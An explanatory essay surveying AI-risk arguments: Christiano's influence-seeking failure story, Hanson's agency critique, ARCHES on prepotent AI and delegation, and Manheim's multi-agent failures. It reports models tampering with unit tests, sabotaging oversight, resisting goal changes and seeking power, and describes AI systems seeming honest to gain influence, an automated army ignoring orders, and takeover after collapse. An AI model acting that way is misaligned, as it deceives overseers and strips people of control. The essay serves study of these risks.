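One reader objected by citing a simulated racing boat whose designers had rewarded it for picking up power-ups. It kept collecting them without finishing the race. The reader argued that if doing what the designers wanted were the best way to gain influence, the boat should have finished, to fool them into leaving the simulation on. Christiano replied that he was mainly worried about selection inside the system, where patterns that expand their influence persist and others disappear, whatever goal the designers set, rather than about a system that is given a goal and works out that influence would help.

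Christiano's argument is about selection, so he meant it to apply to a single computer or to a whole economy. The trial and error could be gradient descent, which adjusts a neural network's internal numbers step by step to improve its score, or it could be engineers repeatedly modifying an automated company and keeping the changes that work. He thought that building AI out of parts that people understand, much as Drexler hoped, might make influence-seeking less likely to appear. But if it did appear, a complicated economy would give it more opportunities to spread.

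Influence-seeking systems would be hard to get rid of. If people give more responsibility to systems that seem honest and helpful, seeming that way becomes the best way to gain influence. Christiano compared suppressing these systems to the work of an immune system, and argued that it succeeds only if the suppressor knows or understands something that its target does not. A bank's auditors, for example, can catch a fraudulent manager as long as they can follow the accounts. If AI systems become too sophisticated for people to follow, AI will have to do the auditing, and the auditing systems will come from the same kind of training.

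At first, influence-seeking systems would mostly make themselves useful. Occasionally one would fail badly, as when an automated company takes its investors' money and disappears. If people handled these small failures well, they might never see a medium-sized one that persuaded them to make costly reforms. Eventually, society would depend on so many automated systems that it could not recover from what Christiano called a correlated automation failure, in which a large number fail together. Influence-seeking systems do best by behaving well while people can still replace the ones that misbehave. Once society is too dependent to recover, they may gain more from the influence they would hold after a collapse.

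Christiano expected the collapse to come when society was already vulnerable, such as during a war or after a serious cyberattack. A few systems would malfunction, which would expose others to conditions unlike those they were trained in and make them malfunction too. Frightened people would make things worse. Afterwards, people would share the world with powerful influence-seeking systems that they probably couldn't remove. He also described a version without a visible disaster, in which a military leader gives an order and the automated army ignores it.

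The AI researcher Richard Ngo doubted that such systems would let this happen, because those with the most influence would also have the most to lose. He noted that the world could not easily recover if every national leader launched a coup at once, but that this did not make simultaneous coups likely. Wei Dai, a long-standing writer on AI risk, pointed to China's warlord era, when many military commanders seized power without much coordination. Ngo replied that he thought coordination would be difficult for systems about as powerful as today's companies, but fairly easy for a few as powerful as countries.

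A later reader complained that Christiano's account of the collapse was too vague to rule anything out, since he didn't specify what the systems would be doing or whether they would need to control armies or infrastructure. The complaint is fair. Christiano wrote a more concrete story in April 2021.

### What readers thought he meant

Dylan Matthews, writing in Vox, presented Part I as a future in which humans become irrelevant but don't necessarily die out. Carl Shulman complained in the comments on Christiano's post that its wording led readers to imagine futures without robot armies, although AI systems in conflict with humanity would end up with overwhelming military force. Vox had also taken "influence" to mean skill at persuading people. Christiano agreed that this was a mistake and said that controlling the military was one of his central examples.

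He accepted that robot armies were important in Part II, but did not expect them to matter early in Part I. He thought people could probably train AI systems to avoid obvious killing, for instance by rewarding actions whose results look acceptable on video, and that the difficulty lay in what the video would not show. He also acknowledged that Part I could mislead readers about timing. The period of drift, when people still had a chance to change course, might be short, and a robot takeover might follow within about a year.

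Ben Pace (2020), in *What Failure Looks Like: Distilling the Discussion*, labelled the two parts "failure by loss of control" and "failure by enemy action". A commenter disliked the second label because nobody in the story means to build an enemy and the systems don't hate anyone. Pace answered that the disaster is both an accident and an attack, since people accidentally build agents that later act against them. Another correction addressed some readers' belief that the systems in Part I are narrow tools that don't act as agents. These systems can be general and capable of planning. The main difference from the systems in Part II is that they still pursue the proxies people gave them.

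### How much of the single-agent picture remains

Christiano dropped the assumption that one system must dominate. AI is widespread in both parts of his story, and the final collapse involves many systems that need not share a plan. A later reviewer described Part II as a "treacherous turn" that happens piecemeal across society. Bostrom used that term for a system behaving well until it is strong enough to rebel.

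Yet Christiano kept more of the older view than his opening suggests, and he wrote that none of his concerns were new. He expected a sufficiently fast takeoff to look more like the familiar story of one system taking over, because AI would have no time to spread through the economy. The same basic problems would then occur inside one laboratory. So in his view, takeoff speed changes where the failure happens and how many systems are involved, but not the technical problem.

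He also treated both parts as consequences of failing to solve intent alignment. Wei Dai listed other ways that advanced AI could lead to disaster, and Christiano classed several of them as separate problems, including the possibility that AI-powered propaganda might leave everyone effectively insane. Wei Dai also suggested that AI systems might merge their goals and so avoid the coordination costs that limit the size of human organisations. Christiano thought this would compound the risks he had described. Wei Dai would instead have classed merging as a separate problem and propaganda as something that compounds those risks. Christiano still analysed the problem in terms of a person or organisation that wants something and a system that may or may not be trying to provide it. Clarke suspected that Part I could happen even if intent alignment were solved, but left that possibility for another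 time.

Christiano's median expectation was that people would solve intent alignment well enough to avoid catastrophe. Shulman thought in-between outcomes were unstable, because people with fairly well-aligned AI would quickly use it to improve alignment further, while people who had lost the power to correct their systems would lose nearly everything. Shulman could also imagine a patchwork in which AI systems had taken over the United States and China while Japan's remained under human control. Christiano's argument is compatible with this multipolar ending, but he did not examine how such powers would deal with one another.

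### Do smarter agents serve people worse?

Robin Hanson, who had argued against Yudkowsky's single-winner scenario in 2008, was also unconvinced by Christiano's scenario with many systems. Hanson (2019), in *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, treated it as an example of the principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a landlord, pays an agent to do a job but can't see everything the agent knows or does. The agent can then earn more than the job would otherwise require, and the principal may get worse service. Economists call the agent's extra earnings an agency rent.

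Hanson thought it plausible that these losses grow in proportion to the work. If AI doubles what people get done, they might lose twice as much to their agents but still be about twice as well off. Christiano's scenario seemed to require the losses to grow so much faster than the benefits that people end up worse off with better AI, and Hanson knew of nothing in the large literature on agency that supported this. Economists have found that agency problems are worse when more is hidden from the principal or when agents can coordinate easily, but they have not found that smarter agents make these problems worse, other things being equal. Many of their models assume perfectly rational agents and still produce only modest rents.

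Hanson asked readers to imagine a twelve-year-old monarch who needs people to manage the kingdom. He thought it far from obvious that the child would be better off with stupid ministers. He accepted that AI might be a special case, but held that those who said so had to make the case for it.

In *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020), Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson asked Christiano whether his scenario needed enormous agency rents. He replied that ordinary rents would be enough to make AI systems collectively rich, and that people could also become wealthier. He worried that people would control a smaller share of the future and might later come into conflict with the AI systems. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless there is a conflict.

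Suppose, using invented figures, that people control 99 units of wealth and AI systems control one. If human wealth triples to 297 units while AI wealth grows to 2,700, people are much richer, but their share of the total has fallen from 99% to about 10%. Economists who study agency can estimate how much an agent extracts from a job, but their models do not cover what the agent later does with the money. Carlier and Davidson gave the example of an agent who uses their wages to buy a gun and shoots the principal.

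This answers the claim that Christiano's scenario requires extraordinary rents, but the scenario still requires AI systems to earn rents and keep them. Hanson and Christiano agreed that AI would get rich through rents. The owners of an AI system can take most of what it produces, and a system that its owner switches off after each job can't easily save anything. If people can run many copies of a system, competition also pushes rents down, because they can choose whichever copy demands least. But copies may find it easy to coordinate, as Hubinger later argued, and in the agency literature that Hanson cited, agency problems are harder when agents can coordinate more easily.

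Carlier and Davidson also questioned how much could be learned from existing models about agents far more capable than their principals. After an extensive search, they found only two papers in which the principal's reasoning was more limited than the agent's. Most models also assume that a court will enforce the contract, but it may be unable to if the agent is stronger than the court. Carlier and Davidson thought people would promptly stop using AI systems that they couldn't hold to an agreement. A commenter replied that people might keep using them if the losses were small compared with the benefits.

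Hanson was not persuaded by the complaint that agency models are narrow and depend on their assumptions, which he said critics could make about any area of theory. He also denied having claimed that the literature was strong evidence against Christiano. His claim was about who had to supply the argument. On that point he seems to be right, because Carlier and Davidson showed that the scenario is compatible with economics, but not that it is likely. They suggested military security as a closer precedent than ordinary employment, since bodyguards have sometimes killed the kings they protected. That precedent is also a problem for Hanson's example of a young monarch, who may benefit from capable ministers for years and still lose the throne to them.

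### Evidence from trained models

Researchers have since tested some steps of Christiano's argument on real systems. The clearest results concern reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its trainers wanted. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined a version of OpenAI's o3-mini trained on programming tasks with a weak grader. The grader ran unit tests, short programs that check whether code works, but did not detect when the model changed the tests themselves. By the end of training, the model tried to cheat this way about 80% of the time, while the baseline model almost never did.

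This supports the step in Part I where trial and error optimizes a proxy in ways that no longer serve its purpose. The grader already had a weakness that training could find, so the 80% figure shows how thoroughly training can exploit a flaw but doesn't measure how common such flaws are.

The same experiment bears on whether a model that cheats at one task starts to misbehave more widely. The cheating model scored 0% on the study's main test of misalignment, as did the other versions of o3-mini. But on a subtler test, it became more likely to sabotage oversight, while the baseline model became less likely to. Christiano had expected no clear line between a system whose proxy has failed and one that no longer pursues the proxy. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was a larger example of a mixture of the two, since the agents seem to have broken into another company mainly for the sake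 of a test.

There is less evidence that training produces influence-seeking. Christiano expects it because influence is useful for many different goals, and this reasoning has some theoretical support. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Christian Tarsney (2025) noted that earlier mathematical results depend on fairly specific assumptions about an agent's goals and the choices it faces. He offered a more general treatment, in which power, under each of several definitions, is useful for a wide range of goals, though to different degrees. But this treatment assumes an agent that already has goals, so it does not show how often training creates one.

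Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, studied training directly. They gave the same 76 tasks to 16 versions of OLMo-3-7B-Think, an open language model, saved at different stages of its later training. The tasks test whether the model reasons in favour of actions such as evading shutdown, hiding unwanted behaviour or copying itself. Another AI model judged the answers.

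The version trained to imitate example answers showed such reasoning on 25.0% of the tasks. The figure rose to 38.2% after training on preferences between pairs of answers, and to 46.1% early in reinforcement learning, which rewarded the model for answers that a program could check, as in mathematics and coding. It then fell to 11.8% in the final version. Between the imitation stage and the end, the model stopped showing the reasoning on 13 tasks and started showing it on only three. In a preliminary test of a larger, 32-billion-parameter model, the rate fell from 35.5% to 22.4% between the same two stages.

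This is evidence against the idea that more optimisation steadily makes a model more influence-seeking. It fits Christiano's reassuring suggestion that training might settle on a policy that does roughly the right thing, at least when the reward comes from short problems that influence would not help to solve. The late fall is more reliable than the early rise, because a second AI judge agreed with the first on 88% of the final version's answers but only 55% near the peak. The study measured what a model wrote in response to a scenario, which may differ from what it would do with real power.

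*SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) tested the actions of seven leading AI models by putting them in charge of a simulated computer system. It set 2,800 tasks in all, in sequences of ten, which gave the models chances to take more power than they needed. For example, a model that had to secure remote logins could also add its own key to keep access afterwards. In some runs, the researchers warned the model that they would terminate it if it passed fewer than 70% of its tests.

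After correcting for errors by the AI judges, Azarm and colleagues estimated that the models sought power in 0% to about 5% of cases, depending on the model. The judges caught every case in a separate check where the researchers had told models to seek power, so the low figures probably aren't due to judges missing obvious attempts. Gaming the task specification and resisting changes to the model's goal were more pronounced problems.

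These results count against Christiano's view that training produces influence-seeking by default, at least for the models and tasks in the two studies. Reward hacking, the failure one would expect from Part I, is easier to find. But if his argument about suppression is right, a capable influence-seeker would behave well in this kind of test. Azarm and colleagues tried to allow for this by making the simulation realistic and by checking the models' stated reasoning for signs that they had recognised a test, though the second check works only if the models write down what they have noticed.

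## ARCHES: many people delegating to many AI systems

Christiano described the problem as one person or organisation trying to get what it wants from AI. In June 2020, Critch and Krueger argued in ARCHES that this picture could be misleading, because there will probably be many powerful AI systems that affect each other, and their many owners will disagree. Critch worked at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and Krueger at Mila, an AI institute in Montreal. They wrote for AI researchers who already wanted to help prevent human extinction and were looking for technical problems to work on. They discussed 29 research directions without ranking them, and did not argue that extinction was likely.

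### Prepotent AI

Critch and Krueger call an AI system "prepotent" if, first, deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, counting the agricultural and industrial revolutions, and second, no group of people alive at the time could stop or reverse the change, even if they all suddenly agreed to. An AI that transformed farming on every continent, but that governments could still switch off, would meet only the first condition. The funder Open Philanthropy already called AI with that much impact "transformative AI".

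ARCHES defines an "AI system" as any collection of automated decision-making units, whether or not they cooperate or have the same owner. The term covers both a single chatbot and a whole economy of competing machines, so either could in principle be prepotent.

The second condition is strict. Carbon emissions continue because people don't all agree to cut them, though they could. An AI economy that kept running for the same reason would not be prepotent, however much damage it did. Critch and Krueger acknowledged that humanity might go extinct while able to prevent it all along, but they did not focus on this, which is surprising in a work so concerned with failures of coordination.

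ARCHES also does not start from superintelligence, which Bostrom had defined as an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field. It argues that an AI could be unstoppable without being good at everything. A virus can kill a large animal by copying itself faster than the immune system can respond, though it is not smarter than the animal. ARCHES suggests three abilities that might be enough: outperforming the world's top scientists and engineers combined, copying itself and consuming resources before people can intervene, and manipulating nations into giving up control of their resources. It also aims to avoid relying on the assumption that a superintelligence behaves roughly like a rational agent, which Bostrom's argument that one would be unstoppable seems to make.

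"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)" (2020), by Andrew Critch and David Krueger, presented prepotence as weaker than superintelligence and likely to come first. This is plausible if a system becomes prepotent through fast copying or manipulation, but a system that does so by outperforming all the top scientists and engineers on Earth would be close to superintelligent.

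Humanity does not have one set of values for an AI to be aligned with, so Critch and Krueger defined misalignment in terms of human survival. They call a prepotent AI misaligned if deploying it would create conditions in which the human species cannot survive. People who disagree about almost everything else can agree that this would be bad. The drawback is that an AI that kept everybody alive in a worldwide prison would not count as misaligned.

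A prepotent AI changes the whole Earth in a way that nobody can stop. ARCHES argued that such an AI would probably be misaligned unless people worked to make it safe, because humans are fragile. People need oxygen, clean water, complex food and a narrow range of temperatures, whereas machines can work on Mars. As the AI's changes to the Earth build up, they are likely to destroy something that people need.

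Suppose, using invented numbers, that human life depends on 20 conditions and that an unstoppable change has a 10% chance of ruining each one independently. The chance that it ruins at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. But if the change ruins either all 20 or none, the chance is 10%. So the argument is much weaker if developers can make a system protect all the conditions together.

Critch and Krueger accepted that careful, coordinated work would lower the risk, but they did not say how much would be enough. They cited both the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory that complex, tightly coupled systems should be expected to fail catastrophically and research on organisations that have operated hazardous technology for decades without incident. They thought that, from many perspectives, trying to match that record with prepotent AI would be an unnecessary risk, since people could build highly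 beneficial AI and still be able to stop it.

### Four kinds of delegation

"Alignment" becomes ambiguous when there are several people or several systems. If one company owns fifty systems, the word might describe each system or the combined effect of all fifty. Critch and Krueger therefore preferred to write about delegation, in which people hand over a task to AI. They divided delegation into four classes, each labelled "single" or "multi" first for the human stakeholders and then for the AI systems. A "single" stakeholder can be a person, or an institution organised well enough to act like one.

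In each class, people need three abilities. Comprehension is understanding how a system works and what it will do. Instruction is telling it what to do. Control is keeping or regaining command of it when comprehension and instruction fail, for example by shutting it down. The table applies these three abilities to AI that runs an electricity grid.

| Class | Comprehension | Instruction | Control |
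|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single: one utility, one system | Why did the system turn off a power station? | How does the utility tell it to protect hospitals first? | Can engineers disconnect it and run the grid themselves? |
| Single/multi: one utility, with separate systems for power stations, batteries and repairs | What will the systems do together? | How should the utility divide the work so that they don't interfere with each other? | What happens if most of them shut down but one keeps running? |
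| Multi/single: three countries, one shared system | Can the countries discuss replacing the system without it finding out? | Who loses power first in a shortage? | Can any one country shut it down, or must all three agree? |
| Multi/multi: three countries, each with its own systems | How can one country check another's systems without learning its secrets? | How can each system serve its owner without causing blackouts next door? | How can the countries stop one of them from modifying its systems dangerously? |

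A system that perfectly obeyed one electric utility would solve the single/single problems, those of one stakeholder delegating to one AI system, but it would not settle how three countries should share electricity in a shortage.

### Why one system might become many

Critch and Krueger did not expect a powerful single/single arrangement to last. Outsiders would want to own the system or share control of it, and its creators might disagree about how to use it, especially if they had never really expected to succeed and so had not discussed it. Either would give one system several stakeholders. There would soon be many systems too, because the creators could make money by selling copies and other research groups would want to build something equivalent. ARCHES calls this the multiplicity thesis: soon after someone can delegate effectively to one powerful AI system, others will probably have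 incentives to share control of it or reproduce it.

The thesis is about incentives, so it does not guarantee that many people will control many systems. The leading company could prevent copying if it sold only access to its AI and its rivals could not build their own. Many instances might still work for many customers, but they would all be copies of one model under one owner, much as in Hubinger's scenario.

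Even if a company kept its system secret, a government could demand a share of control, or the company's directors could disagree. A leader that prevents copying therefore seems most likely to end up in the multi/single class, with several parties arguing over one system. It could avoid this only by using its lead fast enough to ignore everyone else, in which case the single-agent picture would apply again. Epoch AI has measured short leads, which suggests that rivals can usually catch up, at least with released systems.

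If the thesis is right, progress on single/single safety can have mixed effects. It helps with harder cases, since people who cannot instruct one system will not manage a hundred. But a breakthrough may also make companies more willing to deploy AI, and once several do, their systems will interact in ways nobody designed for. Critch and Krueger pointed out that society often learns from releasing a technology too early, but cannot learn from a mistake that kills everyone.

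### Whether people would coordinate in time

An optimist might leave these problems to future diplomats, regulators and engineers, and Critch and Krueger gave two examples that support this view. Scientists discovered that chemicals called CFCs damage the ozone layer, and only 14 years later, in 1987, countries signed the Montreal Protocol against them. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which has no formal hierarchy, has developed the technical standards that networks share.

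ARCHES illustrated the pessimist's view with the stock market's "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, which resulted from competing investors using automated trading systems, and the First World War, in which military tactics lagged behind weapons such as the machine gun. ARCHES also asked readers to imagine that in ten years, half of all people could think a thousand times faster. Science and diplomacy might improve dramatically, but the faster economy might pollute the Earth before anyone could respond, or people might use the upheaval to seize power.

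These cases differ greatly in speed. A 14-year treaty process can deal with a slow chemical problem, but not with trading programs that cause a crash within a day. The optimistic cases are therefore reassuring mainly if AI changes the world slowly.

Critch and Krueger made a value judgement that it is wise to study multi/multi delegation in technical detail before the world becomes unstable enough to need the answers. They did not predict which view would prove right. They thought pessimism was most useful when it led people to prevent what it predicted. This argument is a good reason to do some of this research even if failure is unlikely, but it does not justify taking any particular share of researchers away from single/single work. Later that year, Critch ranked existing research areas, drawing mostly on views he had formed while writing ARCHES.

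### Disasters that nobody is responsible for

Critch and Krueger divided the ways humanity might deploy an AI it could not survive into five types, based on the role of the AI's developers. If no single team was mainly responsible, the disaster counts as uncoordinated development (type 1a). If one team was responsible, it may have failed to recognise that the AI was or would become prepotent (type 1b), or that it was misaligned (type 1c). If the team knew both, either someone or something deployed the AI against the team's wishes (type 1d), or the team allowed the deployment (type 1e).

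Uncoordinated development is the furthest from the single-agent picture. In one example, Group A deploys a powerful system to manage an online service for developing machine learning. The system lacks an ability it would need to be prepotent. Around the same time, Group B publishes an algorithm that supplies the missing ability, and Group A's system finds and uses it. Neither group builds a prepotent AI alone. Some of their members might see the danger, but each group has its own reasons to keep working, just as countries have economic reasons to keep emitting carbon. Testing Group A's system before the algorithm is published would not reveal the problem, and Group B has no dangerous system to test.

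Critch and Krueger called the buildup of such ingredients "AI pollution". They wanted trusted assessments of what people could do by combining publicly available algorithms and hardware. A war between AI systems could also be a case of uncoordinated development. If the war made the Earth uninhabitable, the warring systems together would count as one misaligned prepotent AI.

Critch and Krueger also listed four social conditions that would make disaster more likely: development races (type 2a), economic displacement of humans (type 2b), human enfeeblement (type 2c) and a breakdown in discussion of the risks (type 2d). In a race, teams cut back on safety to beat each other. Discussion might break down if people raise too many false alarms, if AI risk becomes a party-political issue as climate change has, or if researchers stop sharing information they think is dangerous. They suggested no technical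 research for this last condition.

ARCHES describes a scenario that begins with economic displacement. Idealistic people might set up companies that run themselves, perhaps to make finance or manufacturing more transparent and efficient. These companies outcompete human-run ones. Other automated companies then take over mining, oil drilling and forestry, so the automated companies can get raw materials from each other. Eventually they can maintain and expand an economy without humans, and people have nothing to trade for better treatment.

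Critch and Krueger argued that at that point the machine economy as a whole could be prepotent. Its waste or resource use would then endanger people by default, according to the fragility argument. People might survive if the leading companies coordinated to provide something like welfare and environmental protection, but the companies would need a reason to do so other than what humans produce. Economic displacement would have become a case of uncoordinated development, since no person or organisation would be responsible for the whole economy.

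This story does not fully explain why people who lose their economic leverage would also lose the power to stop the machines. People without jobs may still have votes, laws and armies, and an economy is prepotent only if people could not stop it even if they all agreed. The machines would therefore also have to gain control of force, move too fast for people to respond, or make people so dependent that shutting them down would be fatal. In 2021 Critch told a fuller version, which he called the Production Web.

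Even AI that does exactly what people want could lead to enfeeblement. If machines do most human work, people may become physically and mentally weaker. They might then mismanage dangerous technologies they inherited, including some that have nothing to do with AI. They might also become unable to do without AI. If the power grid's engineers forgot how to run it themselves, for example, switching off the AI would no longer be a realistic option. An AI system that people could once control can thus become harder to stop without changing itself, because prepotence in ARCHES depends on what people can do as well as on the AI.

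Critch and Krueger suggested watching for a decline by measuring attention span, literacy, numeracy, working memory, social skills and physical health. Research on how the internet and other media affect health was a start, but most of it was observational. It could find that heavy users slept badly, for instance, but could not easily show whether the technology was the cause.

### The 29 research directions

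For each research direction, Critch and Krueger explained how it might reduce the risk of extinction, what existing work researchers could build on, and how it might do harm. The directions are unevenly spread across the four classes.

| Class | Comprehension | Instruction | Control | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single/single | 5 | 3 | 4 | 12 |
| Single/multi | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Multi/single | 1 | 3 | 1 | 5 |
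| Multi/multi | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

ARCHES calls for multi/multi preparedness, but 20 of its 29 directions have only one human stakeholder, and just four are in the multi/multi class. This is partly because ARCHES puts each direction in the simplest class where it would help, so research on making AI systems easier to inspect counts as single/single although it is useful in every class. But the multi/multi class is also short of problems that researchers were ready to work on. For single/multi control, ARCHES identifies difficulties but no research directions. One difficulty is saying what it would mean to shut down a system that can first send its source code to another one.

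Several multi/single research directions aim to make AI easier to share. If two rival institutes could each halt the other's system, they would have less to fear from each other and less reason to race. Sharing might also restrain a group that would accept some risk of extinction to advance its own political agenda, because its partners would face the same risk for an agenda they don't want. Critch and Krueger warned that these arrangements could also lead to groupthink or collusion against the public.

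One of the multi/multi directions, capacity oversight criteria, is about when outsiders should be able to inspect a private AI project. Farms in the United States become subject to regulations once they pass a certain size or store a certain amount of fuel. AI developers could similarly come under oversight once they had enough computing power, data or communication bandwidth to build a prepotent system.

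To find the threshold safely, researchers would have to study prepotence without creating it. Critch and Krueger proposed starting with games and measuring how extra speed or memory helps one program beat another. They hoped this would lead to a theory that could predict which of two learning systems would dominate, without the need to run the contest. Researchers might combine the theory with models of human thinking to estimate when an AI would learn too quickly for society to adapt.

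The threshold could be the amount of computing power necessary for prepotent AI or an amount sufficient for it. Inspecting every project with the necessary amount would catch all the dangerous ones along with many harmless ones, while inspecting only those with a sufficient amount would spare the harmless ones but might miss a clever team that had less. Critch and Krueger also expected developers to stay just under any published limit, as drivers do with speed limits. A limit on each group would not reliably prevent uncoordinated development, since Group A and Group B might both be below it.

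### When would nobody want to replace a human?

Another multi/multi research direction, human-compatible equilibria, concerns how people could keep a place in an economy full of AI. Critch and Krueger gave the example of Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that specialise in search rankings. Alice lets one of these firms choose her layout. When she falls behind on Google, she lets it choose her headlines too, and eventually it writes every post. In a human-compatible equilibrium, there would be little or no incentive to replace her. An AI system might replace her because it is faster, makes better decisions, or can let others check its reasoning.

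The formal version uses program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a program, and the programs play a game against each other, with each able to read the other's code. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player, after seeing the other's program, would want to replace her own. An ordinary Nash equilibrium only requires that neither player wants to change her strategy.

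Programs that can read each other's code may be able to cooperate where they otherwise would not. Suppose two programs score 3 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, it scores 4 and the other scores 0. In the usual version of this game, the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both defect.

Now suppose each program cooperates if and only if it can prove that the other will cooperate. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that both will cooperate, even though each program's choice depends on the other's. By this theorem, if a formal system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can also prove C. Let C be the statement that both programs cooperate. If C is provable, each program will find the proof and cooperate, which makes C true. The formal system can prove this, so by Löb's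 theorem it can also prove C, and both programs cooperate.

Neither player can do better by submitting a different program. To earn 4 points, the new program would have to defect while the other cooperates, but the other cooperates only if it can prove that the new program will also cooperate. In 2019, Critch showed that a generalisation of Löb's theorem lets such programs cooperate without the endless loop that can occur when each tries to simulate the other.

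A human has no source code for an AI system to read, so Critch and Krueger added a program, P, that models the human, H. The human and an AI system, Q, are in a human-compatible equilibrium if P and Q are in a program equilibrium and P's behaviour with Q is an excellent predictor of H's.

People may be at a disadvantage even if their behaviour can be predicted very accurately. Suppose Q can work with a machine that provably cooperates, or with a person whose cooperation a model predicts with 95% accuracy. With the payoffs above, Q earns 3 points by cooperating with the machine and an average of 2.85 with the person. Other things being equal, Q's owner would choose the machine, so people would have to offer something extra or the rules would have to favour them. Critch and Krueger noted that people would be irreplaceable in a trivial game that rewards only players verified as human, and asked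 whether they would be irreplaceable in any other kind of game in practice. They also warned that this research might lead to machines that work stably with each other but badly with people.

### Earlier research agendas

Critch and Krueger reviewed five technical agendas from 2014 to 2018 to support their claim that the field had concentrated on single/single delegation. By their account, four do not directly address AI that serves several stakeholders: an agenda on superintelligence by Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* by Dario Amodei and colleagues, an agenda on advanced machine learning by Jessica Taylor and colleagues, and one by Jan Leike and colleagues on using feedback from users to learn what they want. The fifth, a 2015 statement of research priorities by Stuart Russell and colleagues, touches on the subject in its section on law and ethics.

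Five documents are a small sample, but they were prominent, and four out of five is a clear pattern. The review is mostly about the number of human stakeholders, though, so it is weaker evidence that researchers had neglected interactions between AI systems. ARCHES cites many papers in which several machines learn to communicate, cooperate or compete. But that work had not been connected to human extinction, which none of the five agendas discussed directly.

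### What readers disputed

Some readers welcomed the new vocabulary. In *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020), a blogger praised the distinctions between delegation and alignment and between prepotent and superintelligent AI. A commenter under LessWrong's post on *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety* was particularly interested in AI pollution. Readers mainly disagreed about how researchers should divide their time.

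In the Future of Life Institute's 2020 podcast interview *Andrew Critch on AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety*, Critch explained why he preferred work on many people and many AI systems to work on single/single alignment. He thought companies would work on single/single alignment anyway because customers want products that do what they ask. Failures among many people and systems often have no single culprit, he argued, so preventing them is nobody's job. He compared this to a patient getting a huge medical bill because nobody completed an authorisation form. The patient could have checked, but the doctor's office could also have sent the right form or warned that it was missing.

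If someone were equally interested in several areas, Critch would therefore recommend work on AI with many stakeholders over transparency, and transparency over robustness. But he thought it mattered more that people choose relevant work they found intellectually rewarding.

He also considered whether one group could avoid the multi/multi problem by building a powerful AI and taking over the world. He replied that many people would resist such a concentration of power, and that it would make the world depend on a single point of failure. He also disliked the idea of an AI that protects humanity but that humanity cannot stop, because everyone would die if its builders got it wrong.

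Rohin Shah, who summarised both ARCHES and the interview in his newsletter, was less worried about multi/multi failures than Critch was. He had estimated a 10% chance of existential catastrophe from a failure of intent alignment if people concerned about the long-term future did nothing to prevent it. He was inclined to give multi/multi failures about the same weight, whereas Critch thought they were far more likely to cause extinction. Shah pointed out that governments, regulators and national security agencies already try to prevent disasters of that kind.

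Shah agreed that multi/multi problems were more neglected, and thought people working on existential risk from AI might be putting 10 to 100 times as much effort into intent alignment. But he expected each unit of effort on intent alignment to achieve more, because it is one fairly well-defined technical problem. Societies had usually dealt with conflicts between many parties through laws and institutions, and he doubted that technical research would contribute as much. He was unsure which area to recommend to someone with technical skills.

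Krueger disagreed with his co-author Critch and doubted that companies' incentives would lead them to solve single/single alignment well enough or soon enough. Shah replied that this doubt was the source of his 10% figure, and that it might explain much of why he worked on intent alignment while Critch preferred multi/multi problems. ARCHES supports multi/multi research without settling this disagreement, since its call for preparedness does not depend on single/single alignment solving itself.

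Krueger and Shah then argued about whether institutions could keep up. Krueger brought up the thought experiment about sudden intelligence, this time with everyone waking up a million times smarter tomorrow. Shah roughly agreed that this would go badly, but his optimism assumed that no such jump would happen. He added that American institutions provide roads, water and electricity, teach children to read and have avoided nuclear war. Krueger answered that they were failing on climate change. Shah accepted that this counted against his view, though probably less than Krueger thought. Climate change is slower than the changes Krueger had in mind, so it is a difficult example for anyone who expects institutions to cope if they have enough time.

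## Research on cooperation between AI systems, 2019 to 2020

ARCHES listed only four research directions for a world where many people delegate to many AI systems. Other researchers were already working on parts of that problem. In 2019 David Manheim classified the ways several optimising systems can fail when they interact. Two larger agendas followed in 2020, one on how powerful AI systems might fail to bargain and one that proposed cooperation as a field of AI research. In November 2020, Critch scored ten existing research areas by how much they might help prevent a catastrophe, and gave some popular safety research the lowest scores.

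### Failures that need more than one optimiser

Manheim began with the same difficulty as Part I of Christiano's story. A system pursues a metric that stands in for its real goal, and under enough optimization pressure the metric stops tracking the goal. Other systems make this worse, because each one has to predict the rest as well as the world. Manheim used poker to show how quickly the complexity grows. Every bet reveals something about a player's cards, so good players bet partly to mislead, and their opponents have to allow for that. A simplified game with two players and three rounds of betting at each stage is about as complex as a game with four players and no betting. Any system that deals with others therefore relies on a rough model of them. Manheim described five ways this can fail.

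In accidental steering, several systems together push the world into a state that at least one of them did not anticipate. Suppose ten fishing fleets each take 7% of a fish stock, and the stock collapses once the total catch passes 60%. Each fleet's catch looks harmless, and no fleet can see what the others take. Manheim gives a real example in which two simple pricing programs on Amazon reacted to each other until an ordinary biology book was priced at tens of millions of dollars.

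Coordination failure is a clash between systems whose goals are compatible or even identical. For example, two laboratories that want the same cure might each have $10 million and bid for shares of a fixed supply of computing time, which the seller divides in proportion to the bids. Each gets half the supply whether both bid $5 million or both bid $1 million, but the higher bids leave each with $5 million for research instead of $9 million. Manheim compared this to scientists who spend their effort on winning grants from a fixed pool.

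The other three classes involve an opponent. In adversarial optimisation, the opponent finds situations that the victim's model handles badly. For example, a trader might make real trades to start a price movement that other people's software will follow. In input spoofing and filtering, the opponent corrupts the victim's evidence. A seller might post fake reviews, or discourage unhappy customers from leaving real ones. In goal co-option, the opponent gains control of something the victim runs on or relies on, and might then change its reward function or the labels on its training data.

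Intent alignment would not remove any of these five problems. The fleets' systems and the dishonest trader's system could all do exactly what their owners asked. Better information about the total catch would help the fleets, but goal co-option is largely a computer security problem. Manheim's examples mostly involve two parties, and he allowed that larger groups might fail in more specific ways. He also pointed out that slower systems are easier to exploit and that older ones become more vulnerable as attackers discover new methods.

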